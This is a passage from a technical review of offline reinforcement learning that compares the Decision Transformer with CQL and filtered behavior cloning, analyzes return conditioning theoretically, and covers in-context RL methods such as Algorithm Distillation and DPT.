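Chen and colleagues described the Decision Transformer's results as comparable to CQL's in three of the four games. Its lead in Breakout is uncertain because the paper gives a spread of 97.5 points around the average. In Seaquest, all the methods were close to random play. CQL has the higher plain average over the four games, 107 to 98, because of its large lead in Qbert.

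The behavior cloning baseline was the same transformer trained on all the data without the returns, so comparing it with the Decision Transformer isolates the effect of the returns. They helped in three games but not in Qbert.

The last column shows the effect of context. The standard models receive the latest 30 steps, or 50 in Pong. With only one step, the Pong score fell from 106.1 to 2.5, even though each state already included several recent video frames. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer history helps the model identify which policy produced the actions, since the data came from an agent that changed as it learned.

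History matters less in some settings. When Janner and colleagues limited their model to one previous step, it predicted the motion of a simulated humanoid about as well as it did with a longer history. The longer history helped more when they hid half of the numbers describing the humanoid's state.

### Simulated robots

D4RL is a collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues used nine of them, three for each of the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. The "medium" data come from a policy that scores about a third as high as an expert, whose score is 100. The "medium-replay" data were collected while an agent was learning to reach the medium level, and the "medium-expert" data combine medium and expert data in equal parts.

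The paper reported an average of 74.7 for the Decision Transformer and 63.9 for CQL. This comparison was flawed. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, published later that year, pointed out that the CQL scores came from an older version of the benchmark, which generally produces lower scores. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) gave scores for the newer version, and Janner and colleagues used the same CQL results:

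| Method | Average over nine datasets |
|---|---|
| CQL, older version | 63.9 |
| CQL, newer version | 77.6 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 78.9 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 |
| Cloning the top 10% | 74.0 |

On equal data, CQL therefore performed slightly better than the Decision Transformer. The Decision Transformer also took 960 minutes to train, compared with 80 for CQL and 10 for cloning, though part of the difference comes from the software. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) raised the same objection about the data versions. Its method, which adds a cloning term to standard value learning, performed about as well as the Decision Transformer and trained much faster.

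### Copying only the best data

A model that learns to act well when given a high return may just be copying the trajectories that had high returns. Chen and colleagues tested this by training policies to imitate only the steps from the best episodes. They tried several cutoffs, and the top 10 percent worked best when averaged across the robot tasks. They used these policies to understand the Decision Transformer rather than as a practical method, because finding the best cutoff requires testing each policy in the environment.

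The Decision Transformer paper compared its method with cloning the top 10 percent of the data, using the medium and medium-replay datasets and adding a robot arm task called Reacher. Cloning averaged 56.7. The paper gives 56.1 for the Decision Transformer, but the individual scores it lists average 54.9. Reacher accounts for the gap between the two methods. Without it, cloning averages 61.6 and the Decision Transformer 61.7.

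On Atari, cloning the top 10 percent did much worse than the Decision Transformer in every game. The top 10 percent contained only about 50,000 steps, and cloning it also did worse than cloning all the data. Chen and colleagues concluded that when data are scarce, the Decision Transformer can benefit from trajectories unlike those it is supposed to produce. The robot datasets are much larger, so the weaker trajectories helped less there.

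### Rewards that come at the end

In Key-to-Door, an agent passes through a room with a key, then an empty room, then a room with a door. It gets a reward for reaching the door only if it picked up the key. The training data came from agents that acted at random, and the Decision Transformer took the whole episode so far as input.

| Method | 1,000 random trajectories | 10,000 random trajectories |
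|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 71.8% | 94.6% |
| CQL | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Cloning all trajectories | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Cloning successful trajectories | 69.9% | 95.1% |

Random actions succeed 3.1 percent of the time, so 10,000 trajectories should contain about 310 successes. CQL has to pass the value of the reward back step by step through the empty room. The Decision Transformer receives the eventual return at every step, including the one where the agent picks up the key. Cloning the successful trajectories uses the same information and did equally well, so beating CQL does not require a transformer that links distant events.

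Chen and colleagues did find signs of such links in a version that also predicted the return. Its estimated chance of success changed with events such as picking up the key, and its attention concentrated on the steps near the key and the door. The attention pattern alone does not show that the model used those steps to make its prediction.

Another experiment used a version of the Hopper data in which each episode's entire reward came at the last step. Every return-to-go in an episode then equals the total return and labels the whole trajectory.

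| Hopper data | Decision Transformer, normal rewards | Decision Transformer, delayed rewards | CQL, normal rewards | CQL, delayed rewards | Cloning the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 67.6 | 60.7 | 58.0 | 5.2 | 65.9 |
| Medium-replay | 82.7 | 78.5 | 48.6 | 2.0 | 70.6 |
| Medium-expert | 107.6 | 107.3 | 111.0 | 9.0 | 102.6 |

Later experiments only partly reproduced CQL's collapse. In *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), CQL scored 73.9 on medium and 83.1 on medium-replay data with delayed rewards, though its results varied widely between runs. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) compared methods on all nine robot datasets with delayed rewards. The Decision Transformer kept its overall advantage over CQL, averaging 75.4 to CQL's 40.8, but cloning the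 top 10 percent of trajectories with a small feedforward network averaged 78.2.

### Requested and achieved returns

If the model uses the target return, changing the target should change its behavior. Srivastava and colleagues had found a correlation of about 0.98 between requested and achieved returns for one agent trained to land a simulated spacecraft. But correlation does not measure accuracy, since an agent that always achieved half the requested return would have a perfect correlation.

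Chen and colleagues plotted the returns the model achieved against the returns requested and found a strong correlation in every task. In Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker, the two matched almost perfectly over much of the range. In Seaquest, the model sometimes exceeded the best return in the data when asked to. The correlation suggests that one network had learned a range of policies, from poor to good, and that the user could choose among them.

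Later tests were less favorable. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) reported that the original model cannot reliably match the target return. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested several Decision Transformer variants with 30 episodes per target and found large gaps between requested and achieved returns. On HalfCheetah, one of the tasks where the match had been near-perfect in 2021, changing the target had almost no effect. Differences in the data and software may partly explain the conflicting results.

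The model can reach a low loss without using the target return if the state and recent actions are enough to predict the next action. Yang and Zhang therefore added a penalty that applies when a higher target leads to an action with a lower estimated value. This penalty brought achieved returns closer to the targets.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that training does not constrain what the model does when the target is far above any return in the data. Even a return in the data can be misleading if it came from luck rather than a good action.

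### Learning to act without learning to learn

In 2021, the Decision Transformer showed that a transformer could learn competent policies from fixed records by predicting actions, without value estimates or further trials. It was a serious alternative to offline Q-learning, even after the correction to the robot scores. Including returns in the input also let it produce good behavior from mostly poor data, as in Key-to-Door, where imitating all the data failed.

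These experiments did not test whether the network had learned a reinforcement learning algorithm, which would use new experience to produce a better policy. The Decision Transformer learned only through gradient descent, and its weights stayed fixed after training. In the Atari and D4RL tests, its input covered at most 50 recent steps and started fresh each episode, so the model could not use a failed attempt to improve the next one.

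Chen and colleagues tested each model in the environment that had produced its training data, so its weights could already contain a suitable policy. In Garg and colleagues' regression experiments, by contrast, every prompt used a new function. A comparable test for reinforcement learning would use unfamiliar tasks and an input long enough to hold several attempts, and measure whether later attempts earned higher returns.

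## Whether the Decision Transformer does more than copy the best data

If a high target return only makes the Decision Transformer imitate the best episodes in its data, cloning those episodes alone should work as well. In the original tests, cloning the best 10 percent of the data did about as well as the Decision Transformer on simulated robots, but far worse on Atari games. To settle the question, researchers have analyzed mathematically what return conditioning learns and compared it with simpler methods.

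### What the model learns with unlimited data

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) analyzes return-conditioned methods in general. The analysis covers the Decision Transformer if the "state" includes the recent history.

Suppose the model has unlimited data and fits them perfectly. For a target return R, it then gives each action the share that the action had among recorded episodes with that return. By Bayes' rule, this is

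π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) · P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

Here β(a | s) is how often the data contain action a in state s. P(R | s, a) is how often return R followed that action, and P(R | s) is how often it followed the state overall. The model therefore starts from the action frequencies in the data and raises the probability of actions that led to R more often than usual. The formula does not include an action's average return.

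Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed with a gamble between two actions why this matters. Each action pays either 1 or 0. With their parameter ε set to 0.1, 1,000 recorded episodes would contain:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of paying 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Episodes in the data | 100 | 900 |
| Episodes that paid 1 | 90 | 90 |

Each action accounts for half of the winning episodes, so with a target of 1 the model picks each action half the time. Its expected return is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, while always taking action 1 would earn 0.9. Return conditioning improves on the data's average return of 0.18, but the better action is so rare in the data that the model picks it no more often than the worse one. The only other return in the data is 0, and with that target the model picks action 2 about 99 percent of the time.

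More data would not help, because the winning episodes would still split evenly between the two actions. Q-learning would estimate the actions' values as 0.9 and 0.1 and choose action 1. Cloning only the winning episodes would give the same even split as setting the target return to 1. In general, filtered cloning follows the same formula, with "a return of at least the cutoff" in place of "a return of exactly R".

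### A guarantee for nearly deterministic tasks

Return conditioning works much better when chance plays little part. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and a perfect fit,

requested return − expected return ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

The symbols have these meanings:

- H is the number of steps in an episode, each with a reward between 0 and 1.
- ε limits the role of chance. For every state and action, the reward and next state differ from one fixed outcome with a probability of at most ε.
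- α measures how well the data cover the target. From every starting state, at least a share α of the episodes had exactly the requested return.

The target must also fall by each reward received, as it does in the Decision Transformer. In the gamble, H is 1, ε is 0.1 and α is 0.18, so by the bound the gap can be at most 0.76. The actual gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The bound grows quickly with episode length. With 100 steps and α = 0.1, it guarantees a gap of at most 5 points only if ε is below about 0.00004, or one surprise in 24,000 actions. For a suitable target, a similar bound, with 3 in place of 2, limits the distance from the best possible policy. The method finds an optimal policy if chance plays no part, the target is the best possible return, and some episodes in the data achieved that return.

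Dynamic programming doesn't need a nearly deterministic environment or a well-chosen target. But its guarantees depend on assumptions about which value functions the network can represent, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues consider these less intuitive than the assumptions of supervised learning.

### When good returns are too rare to learn from

Even in a deterministic environment, α can be extremely small. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed an example in which the agent first chooses between two branches. On the good branch, each further step earns 1 point, but the data-collecting policy takes that step only one time in ten. On the poor branch, each step earns half a point, and the policy takes it half the time.

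Reaching a return of 3 takes three steps on the good branch, with a probability of about (1/10)³ = 0.001, and six steps on the poor branch, with a probability of about (1/2)⁶ = 0.016. A target of 3 therefore steers the model to the poor branch, as does every other positive return that the poor branch can produce.

The poor branch can produce any return up to H/2, but none above it. In a 20-step episode, that limit is 10 points, and at most one in 10 billion recorded episodes would exceed it. The number of episodes needed grows roughly as 10 to the power H/2. Dynamic programming can work with far fewer because it only needs examples of the individual steps. Once the data include a step on the good branch that earns 1 point and can be repeated, dynamic programming can calculate the value of repeating that step.

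A neural network might still generalize from common low returns to rare high ones. To test this, Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded 100 random walks of a point on a plane with a goal region in the middle. In one version, the point earned 1 per step in the goal region and lost 1 per step in a ring around it. Walks that reached the goal usually lost more in the ring than they gained in the goal region. Neither the Decision Transformer nor a return-conditioned feedforward network learned to achieve a positive return. When the reward rose gradually toward the goal, return conditioning worked well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning, a form of dynamic programming for offline data.

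### Good decisions and good luck

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) examined the problem of chance in more detail in *You Can't Count on Luck*. In their example, three actions appear equally often in the data. One always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the third also has a negative average.

Among episodes with a return of 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used a gamble that paid off. A model given a target of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time. Since the gamble returns −2.5 on average, the model's average return is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 = −0.17. The losing gambles have different returns, so they don't affect what the model does at this target.

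Paster and colleagues proved that this kind of training can reliably reach a target only if the target is independent of luck. More precisely, someone who already knows the states and actions so far must not be able to predict the next state any better by also knowing the target. The return of a single episode often fails this test. The average return of a way of acting can pass it, and their repair, called ESPER, is based on such averages:

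1. A network sorts the trajectories into groups. Its training favors groups that help predict the agent's actions and penalizes groups that help a second network predict what the environment does next.
2. Another network estimates the average return of each group.
3. The Decision Transformer trains on these averages in place of the actual returns.

In the example, all episodes with the risky action, whether won or lost, would form one group with an average return of −2.5. A target of 1 would then select only the safe action.

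Paster and colleagues tested the repair on the gamble and on two games, with three training runs each. One game was Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes neglects the rightmost column. The other was a version of 2048, a puzzle in which the player merges numbered tiles and new tiles appear at random. The highest possible average score in each was 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning (CQL) | Decision Transformer with ESPER |
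|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four result is uncertain because the paper's text gives the Decision Transformer's score as no more than 0.2. As the theory predicts, increasing the data from 250,000 to 5 million steps did not improve the Decision Transformer in the game 2048.

An ordinary Decision Transformer later did much better on the game 2048, scoring 0.93, higher than ESPER had. Wang and colleagues, who removed the returns from the Decision Transformer's input sequence in 2026, trained this ordinary version on the data set-up from the ESPER experiments.

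One possible reason is that their version always takes the most probable action. In the three-action example, this rule would avoid the gamble, because the safe action has a probability of two-thirds. But the rule would choose the gamble if it appeared in the data more than twice as often as the safe action, because the gamble would then be the most probable action.

Most standard benchmarks can't reveal this weakness because their environments are deterministic or nearly so. In *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues added random noise to the actions of trained robot policies. With good training data and moderate noise, the Decision Transformer lost about as much performance as CQL. With poorer data and stronger noise, CQL held up better. They added the noise only during testing, so the experiment measures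 how well the policies cope with disturbances, not whether they had learned to copy lucky actions.

### Joining parts of different trajectories

A dataset can contain every step of a good path without containing the whole path. Suppose it has two kinds of episodes, and only reaching the goal earns a point:

- A → M → dead end, with a return of 0
- B → M → goal, with a return of 1

The best path from A goes through M to the goal. Dynamic programming finds it easily because the second kind of episode gives M a value of 1, and the first shows that A leads to M, so A also has a value of 1.

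The training data for return conditioning contain no episode that starts at A and returns 1. With a target of 0, the model goes from M to the dead end, as in the data. With a target of 1, its behavior at A depends on how the network extrapolates. The Decision Transformer also takes the history as input, and every recorded episode that went from A to M ended at the dead end, so even a target of 1 at M may not lead to the goal.

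Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this in a task with a moving point and a wall. Some recorded paths went upward from the start, and others went from the left side to the goal. A return-conditioned feedforward network, given only the current state and the target return, joined the two kinds of path almost as well as dynamic programming did. The Decision Transformer failed completely because it followed the upward paths past the point where it should have turned toward the goal.

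The feedforward network also failed when the researchers added paths that went right from the start. It had succeeded in the easier version by copying the usual first move, without relying on the target return. That move happened to take it to a point where it could follow the other paths.

This seems to conflict with the random-walk experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which some of the generated paths combined parts of different walks. But the graph was so small that many walks overlapped, so the model could often find a suitable continuation. The experiment therefore does not show that the method can combine walks reliably.

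Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, measured this limit on the robot benchmark Hopper. They removed a growing share of the best episodes from its medium-replay data, which come from an agent at many stages of learning. CQL generally scored higher than the best remaining episode, but the Decision Transformer never did.

### Adding value estimates back

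Yamagata and colleagues repaired the training data instead of the network. They first trained CQL to estimate the value V of each state. Then they worked backward through every episode and recalculated its returns-to-go:

Rₜ₋₁ = rₜ₋₁ + max(Rₜ, V(sₜ))

If the estimated value of the next state is higher than the return the episode earned from there, the estimate replaces that return. In the example above, the first episode earned nothing after M, but M has a value of 1. The return-to-go at A therefore rises from 0 to 1, which gives the model an example of moving from A to M with a target of 1. The later move to the dead end keeps its return-to-go of 0.

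CQL's estimates are supposed to stay below the true values, so if an estimate is higher than the recorded return, a better continuation should exist. Even after the repair, the history can still be a problem for the transformer, because it has to apply what happened after B → M to a path that began at A.

On a small grid with only poor episodes, the Decision Transformer scored 15.9, CQL 40.0 and the repaired version 42.2. The gains in mazes were less complete:

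| Maze, reward only at the goal | Decision Transformer | CQL | Repaired version | Repaired version with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 31.0 | 94.7 | 57.3 | 82.9 |
| Medium | 8.2 | 41.8 | 13.3 | 48.5 |
| Large | 2.3 | 49.6 | 31.0 | 62.0 |

CQL gives less weight to distant rewards, so its estimates were often too low to replace the recorded returns. The last column shows the results when Yamagata and colleagues discounted the returns in the same way. They used a different discount factor for the large maze, and the results vary considerably between runs.

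Value estimates also bring back some problems that the Decision Transformer avoids. On one version of the Walker data with delayed rewards, CQL overestimated the value of most states, and using its estimates lowered the Decision Transformer's score from 51.6 to 29.6. Making CQL more pessimistic raised the score to 46.9, still below the original.

Other fixes change the model or its training. Wang and colleagues describe the Elastic Decision Transformer as adapting the length of the history. In the example, a model that ignores the step from A to M could follow the episode from B to the goal. But shortening the history does not pass the value of M back to A, as dynamic programming does.

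In 2024, Hu and colleagues introduced the Q-value Regularized Decision Transformer, which uses estimated action values in training. According to Omori and colleagues, it consistently outperformed both ordinary Decision Transformers and classical dynamic programming methods on the D4RL robot benchmarks. Like the relabeled returns, the action values carry information between trajectories, which supervised learning on recorded returns alone does not do.

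### Comparisons with simpler methods

In *RvS* (2021), Scott Emmons and colleagues questioned whether a transformer was needed. They trained feedforward networks to predict actions from the current state and a target, such as a return. According to Paster and colleagues' summary, the main finding was that a two-layer network with enough regularization can outperform transformers with a fraction of the computation, and that most of the tasks do not require a transformer. Paster and colleagues also found that feedforward networks performed about as well as transformers in their own games of chance.

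Bhargava and colleagues made a more favorable case for the Decision Transformer. They compared it with CQL and ordinary behavior cloning, using five training runs for each result. They tested the methods on the walking robots from the original experiments and on a robot arm that has to lift a cube or move a can. The arm's data came from a learning program at various stages of training.

| Task and rewards | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning all data |
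|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, reward at each step | 77.5 | 83.6 | 38.7 |
| Walking, total reward at the end | 76.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| Robot arm, reward at each step | 89.6 | 35.2 | 57.2 |
| Robot arm, reward for success | 88.2 | 30.0 | 57.2 |

They concluded that the Decision Transformer does better than CQL and plain cloning when rewards are sparse or the data are poor. CQL did better on walking tasks with ordinary rewards and in mazes that require stitching. Plain cloning did best on data from people controlling a robot arm. When the operator was skilled, cloning succeeded in 91.3 percent of attempts, averaged over three tasks, compared with 83.1 percent for the Decision Transformer.

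These comparisons did not include cloning only the best episodes. Omori and colleagues added this method in 2025 and otherwise followed the same set-up closely. For the robot arm, they kept only the successful episodes.

On the walking robots with delayed rewards, filtered cloning averaged 78.2 to the Decision Transformer's 75.4 and scored higher on seven of the nine datasets. On the robot arm, filtered cloning succeeded in 89 percent of attempts and the Decision Transformer in 86 percent. Filtered cloning's feedforward network had roughly 500,000 weights, about half as many as the transformer, and trained about three times faster.

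The similar scores make sense because, when the whole reward comes at the end, the return-to-go only labels the episode as good or bad. A high target makes the Decision Transformer imitate the good episodes, and filtering selects the same episodes before training.

Filtered cloning's lead on the walking tasks is too small to establish that it is better. The standard deviations average about 6 points for both methods, and most of the gap comes from the medium-replay data for Hopper, where filtered cloning scored 93.5 and the Decision Transformer 71.6. Without that dataset, the averages are 76.3 and 75.9. Bhargava and colleagues had obtained a higher score for the Decision Transformer on the same dataset, 82.2, and an overall average of 76.6.

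Omori and colleagues also trained the Decision Transformer on only the best episodes. Its average score on walking fell from 75.4 to 72.9, which suggests that it had learned something from the weaker episodes. On the robot arm, filtering raised its success rate to 91 percent.

They ask whether the Decision Transformer is ever preferable for robot tasks with raw states, where the input lists quantities such as joint positions. Their experiments did not include tasks with images, such as the Atari games on which the original Decision Transformer beat filtered cloning.

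### New ways to supply the return

The 2026 design by Wang and colleagues uses only the latest return to rescale and shift the final vector. It averaged 82.6 on nine walking datasets, about 10 percent higher than the ordinary Decision Transformer's 75.0. Nearly half of the gain came from one dataset, Hopper-medium, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4. Both versions scored 0.93 on the game 2048.

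Removing older returns, which the researchers had argued are redundant, does not explain the improvement. When they kept the original design and only blocked attention to older returns, the average rose to just 75.3. How the latest return enters the network therefore seems to matter more. This fits the 2019 finding that a target works better when it multiplies signals inside the network.

In *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, the same group (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested another design on harder tasks. The design combines the returns with the states, in most versions before the transformer processes them. On six datasets for a simulated robotic hand, they report an average of 53.1, compared with 32.2 for the ordinary Decision Transformer. The 53.1 average uses the best of eight versions for each dataset. The best single version averaged 48.3, which is still a large gain.

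The earlier method of rescaling vectors with the return did not work well on the robotic hand. Wang and colleagues suggest that small movements of the hand can cause sudden jumps in reward, so the sequence of returns contains information that is not clear from the states and actions. If so, past returns are redundant on some tasks but useful on others. Both designs also shorten the input by a third, which reduces the main computation in attention to four-ninths of its original amount, not counting the computation needed to add the return in another way.

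### Separating the transformer, the return and the data

The Decision Transformer differs from ordinary cloning in both its architecture and its use of returns. To separate the two, Bhargava and colleagues trained the same transformer on the robot arm without returns. The averages below come from their success rates, in percent:

| Source of the data | Feedforward network, no returns | Transformer, no returns | Transformer with returns |
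|---|---|---|---|
| Learning program | 63.5 | 59.6 | 91.3 |
| One skilled operator | 75.8 | 61.7 | 62.7 |
| Several operators of varying skill | 62.5 | 53.0 | 54.2 |

On data from the learning program, replacing the feedforward network with a transformer lowered the average score by 4 points, and adding the returns raised it by 32. This data mixed successes and failures, so the returns could distinguish them. The human demonstrations all had the same return, and adding the returns made almost no difference. On those demonstrations, the feedforward network did better than the transformer with or without returns.

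The transformers in this comparison received only the current step, so they could not use their ability to combine information from a long history. In further tests, a longer history helped on Atari, where 64 steps worked best, but not on the walking robots. The physical state of a simulated robot already contains nearly everything needed to choose the next action, while a few frames of a game may not.

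On Atari, five times as much data raised the Decision Transformer's average score by a factor of 2.5, while adding layers without more data brought no benefit and may have lowered the score. On the walking robots, more data never made the Decision Transformer worse, even when the additional episodes were poor. When data was added starting with the best episodes, the Decision Transformer needed about 20 percent of it to reach its highest score, while CQL needed about 5 percent.

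For robot tasks with raw state inputs, most of the Decision Transformer's advantage over plain behavior cloning comes from using returns to distinguish good episodes from bad ones. Filtered cloning gets much the same benefit with less computation. The transformer contributes more when the history matters, as in Atari. The quality of the data still limits both methods, because neither can reliably combine parts of mediocre episodes into a better one without value estimates.

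## Learning a reinforcement learning algorithm from training histories

A reinforcement learning algorithm does better in later episodes because it learns from earlier ones. The Decision Transformer cannot improve in this way. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* whether a transformer could learn the process of improvement.

One can treat a learning algorithm as a policy whose choices depend on the whole history of states, actions and rewards. In principle, behavior cloning can therefore copy an algorithm if the training records show an agent improving and the model's input is long enough to include that improvement. The Decision Transformer's input was too short for this because it covered only 30 or 50 steps of a game, in which an agent learns very little.

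### Three stages

Algorithm Distillation works as follows:

1. Researchers run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the source, on many separate tasks. They save each agent's complete training history, from its first random attempts to its final policy.
2. They train a single transformer on random stretches of these histories, each spanning several episodes, to predict every action from what came before it.
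3. They place the transformer in a new task with an empty input. It acts, and each observation, action and reward joins its input. When the input is full, the oldest entries drop out. The weights do not change.

The training loss is

L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here n indexes the training tasks, t indexes the steps, hₜ₋₁ is the history so far, and oₜ is the current observation. The loss is the usual next-token loss applied to actions. The input includes rewards but no target return.

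The model is trained to predict actions, not to get high scores. In the training data, slightly better episodes usually follow a run of mediocre ones, so to predict the actions accurately, the model has to estimate how good the recent policy was and what an improved version would do.

### Finding hidden goals by trial and error

Laskin and colleagues chose tasks in which the agent cannot tell from its observations where the goal is, so it has to explore. They mainly compared Algorithm Distillation with RL², an earlier method that trains a recurrent network by reinforcement learning to earn high returns over several episodes. RL² interacts with the environment during training, while Algorithm Distillation uses only recorded training histories, so they treated RL²'s final score after a billion environment steps as an approximate upper limit.

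The simplest task was a bandit, in which the agent picks one of ten arms with unknown payoffs in each of 100 trials. The source algorithm was UCB (upper confidence bound), which adds a bonus to the estimated payoff of rarely tried arms and picks the arm with the highest total. The reward lay under odd-numbered arms 95 percent of the time in training and under even-numbered arms 95 percent of the time in the test, so a model that had only learned to favor odd-numbered arms would fail. Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well as UCB on the reversed pattern, while RL² did well only on the training pattern.

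The other tasks required navigation:

| Environment | What the agent has to find | Final score compared with RL² |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | A hidden cell in a 9 × 9 grid | Equal |
| Dark Room (Hard) | A hidden cell in a 17 × 17 grid, with a single reward | Equal |
| Dark Key-to-Door | A hidden key, then a hidden door, in a 9 × 9 grid | Equal |
| Water maze | A hidden platform in a 3D pool, from images | Within 13% |

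In Dark Key-to-Door, the key and the door can each be in any of 81 cells, which gives 6,561 tasks. The training data covered fewer than 2,000 of them, but the model came close to the best possible score on test tasks that were mostly new.

As a control, Laskin and colleagues trained the same transformer, with equally long inputs, only on the actions of fully trained experts. This model mostly failed to improve, and in some environments its score fell over time. An expert goes straight to the goal, so the data contained no examples of searching for it. The control improved slightly in Dark Key-to-Door, where the agent starts each episode in a random cell, sometimes beside the key.

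The researchers also filled both models' inputs with episodes from a half-trained agent. The expert-trained model roughly maintained that agent's level of performance. The model trained on learning histories improved until it was nearly optimal, and reached that level sooner when the examples were better.

Learning also depended on input length. Improvement first appeared when the input held about one episode, and near-optimal learning needed two to four. The transformer was less essential, since a recurrent network trained on the same histories also learned in context, though consistently less well.

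### Why the copy can need less data than its source

Algorithm Distillation needed far fewer steps in a new task than the algorithms that produced its training data. One reason is that those algorithms ran many agents in parallel, 100 in the grid rooms and 16 in the water maze, and pooled their experience. The researchers saved each agent's history separately. If 100 agents each have a record of 200 episodes, the source algorithm used 20,000 episodes in all, but a model that imitates one record can improve over 200 episodes.

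The second reason also applies to a source with a single agent. Gradient descent changes a policy only slightly at each update, so neighboring episodes are similar. Laskin and colleagues trained single agents for 2,000 episodes on each of 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks and kept only every tenth episode. In the shortened histories, each episode improves on the previous one by about ten times as much, and the transformer learned to improve at this faster pace.

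The source algorithms ended with slightly higher scores, but they trained a separate network for each task, whereas the transformer used one set of weights for all of them.

Collecting the histories takes a lot of resources, and the training can be unreliable. In *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) point out that in-context ability can fade as training continues and that the loss does not reliably show whether it has appeared. They built in an attention layer that finds earlier occurrences of the current sequence of states, so the model did not have to learn this operation. In one Dark Room test, finding good training settings took just over 20 random tries for their model, compared with more than 400 for the standard model. In Key-to-Door, their model needed up to 27 times less data. Neither model could generalize after training on only ten goals.

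### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, changed what the transformer predicts. Each training example for their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) contains a set of recorded steps D from one task, a state s from the same task, and the best action a* in that state. The recorded steps can come from an agent that acted at random. The loss is

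L(θ) = −Σⱼ log P_θ(a* | s, Dⱼ)

where Dⱼ contains the first j steps, so the model learns to answer with little evidence as well as with a lot. The trained model can work from a fixed set of records or start with none and add its own experience.

Lee and colleagues first trained their transformer on bandits with five arms. When learning online, it matched UCB and Thompson sampling, two standard exploration methods, even though its training had never required it to explore. It also handled rewards that were noisier or less noisy than those in training.

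Next, they trained the transformer on bandits in which a hidden linear rule linked the payoffs of different arms. The training records came from a version of Thompson sampling that did not use this rule. The transformer clearly outperformed Thompson sampling and came close to LinUCB, a method that is given the features of the arms that matter. The best-action labels came from the true payoffs, so the model could learn about the rule from them even though the recorded behavior did not use it.

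In a 10 × 10 Dark Room, Lee and colleagues trained DPT on 80 goals and tested it on the other 20. Given random records with an average return of 1.1, DPT achieved an average return of 61.5. Without any records, it found new goals faster than Algorithm Distillation did. DPT's main weakness is that labeling its training data requires knowing the best action in every training task. When the researchers instead took the labels from agents trained by reinforcement learning, performance fell only slightly.

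### Inferring the task and acting as the teacher would

The two methods have a common mathematical description. As with return conditioning, a model that fits its data perfectly gives each action a the share it has among training examples with the same context x, meaning the history and the current state. Because the examples come from different tasks M, this share is

π(a | x) = Σ_M P(M | x) · P(a | x, M)

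By Bayes' rule, P(M | x) is proportional to how common task M is in training times how likely it is to produce the context x. P(a | x, M) is how often the teacher takes action a in that context and task. The model therefore behaves as if it picked a task at random with probability P(M | x) and then acted as the teacher would in that task. This is called posterior sampling, because a "posterior" is a probability updated on evidence, here the context. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) derives the formula for Algorithm Distillation, and Lee and colleagues prove a corresponding result for DPT.

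Suppose there are two equally common bandits. In the first, arm A pays 80 percent of the time and arm B 20 percent. In the second, the payoffs are reversed. DPT's teacher always picks the better arm, so the model should pick A with the probability that A is better:

| Results so far | Probability of picking A |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A paid once | 80% |
| A paid twice | 94% |
| A failed once | 20% |

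The model performs Thompson sampling, trying both arms while the evidence is weak and settling on one as the evidence accumulates. Its exploration comes from uncertainty about the right label, so it did not have to be trained to explore.

For Algorithm Distillation, the formula often simplifies. If the model's input history contains everything the source algorithm relied on, the source's next action depends only on that history, whatever the task, so P(a | x, M) is the same for every M and the model just copies the source. Inferring the task matters when the model has less information than the source had. In the grid rooms, for example, each agent benefited from what 99 others had found, but the transformer received only a few episodes from one agent.

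In *Transformers as Decision Makers*, Lin, Bai and Mei (2024) draw the same distinction in a framework that covers both methods. Algorithm Distillation imitates its source, so it performs poorly if the source does. DPT imitates Thompson sampling even if a poor agent produced its records, though better records can reduce the number of examples it needs.

Lee and colleagues' proof assumes, among other things, that the model fits the training distribution exactly and that the recorded actions depend only on what the agent taking them had observed. If that agent also knew the goal, its actions would contain clues to the task. A model that learned to rely on those clues could fail in a new task, where the earlier actions are its own and were chosen without knowing the goal.

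The proof also requires a small change to DPT for tasks with more than one step. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be at either end of a corridor. Posterior sampling picks one end and goes there. The practical version of DPT makes a new random choice at every step, so it may turn back and forth. The modified version also receives the states and actions from the current episode, which lets it keep heading for the same end. The navigation experiments used the unmodified version, which only approximates posterior sampling.

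### Improvement without a learning teacher

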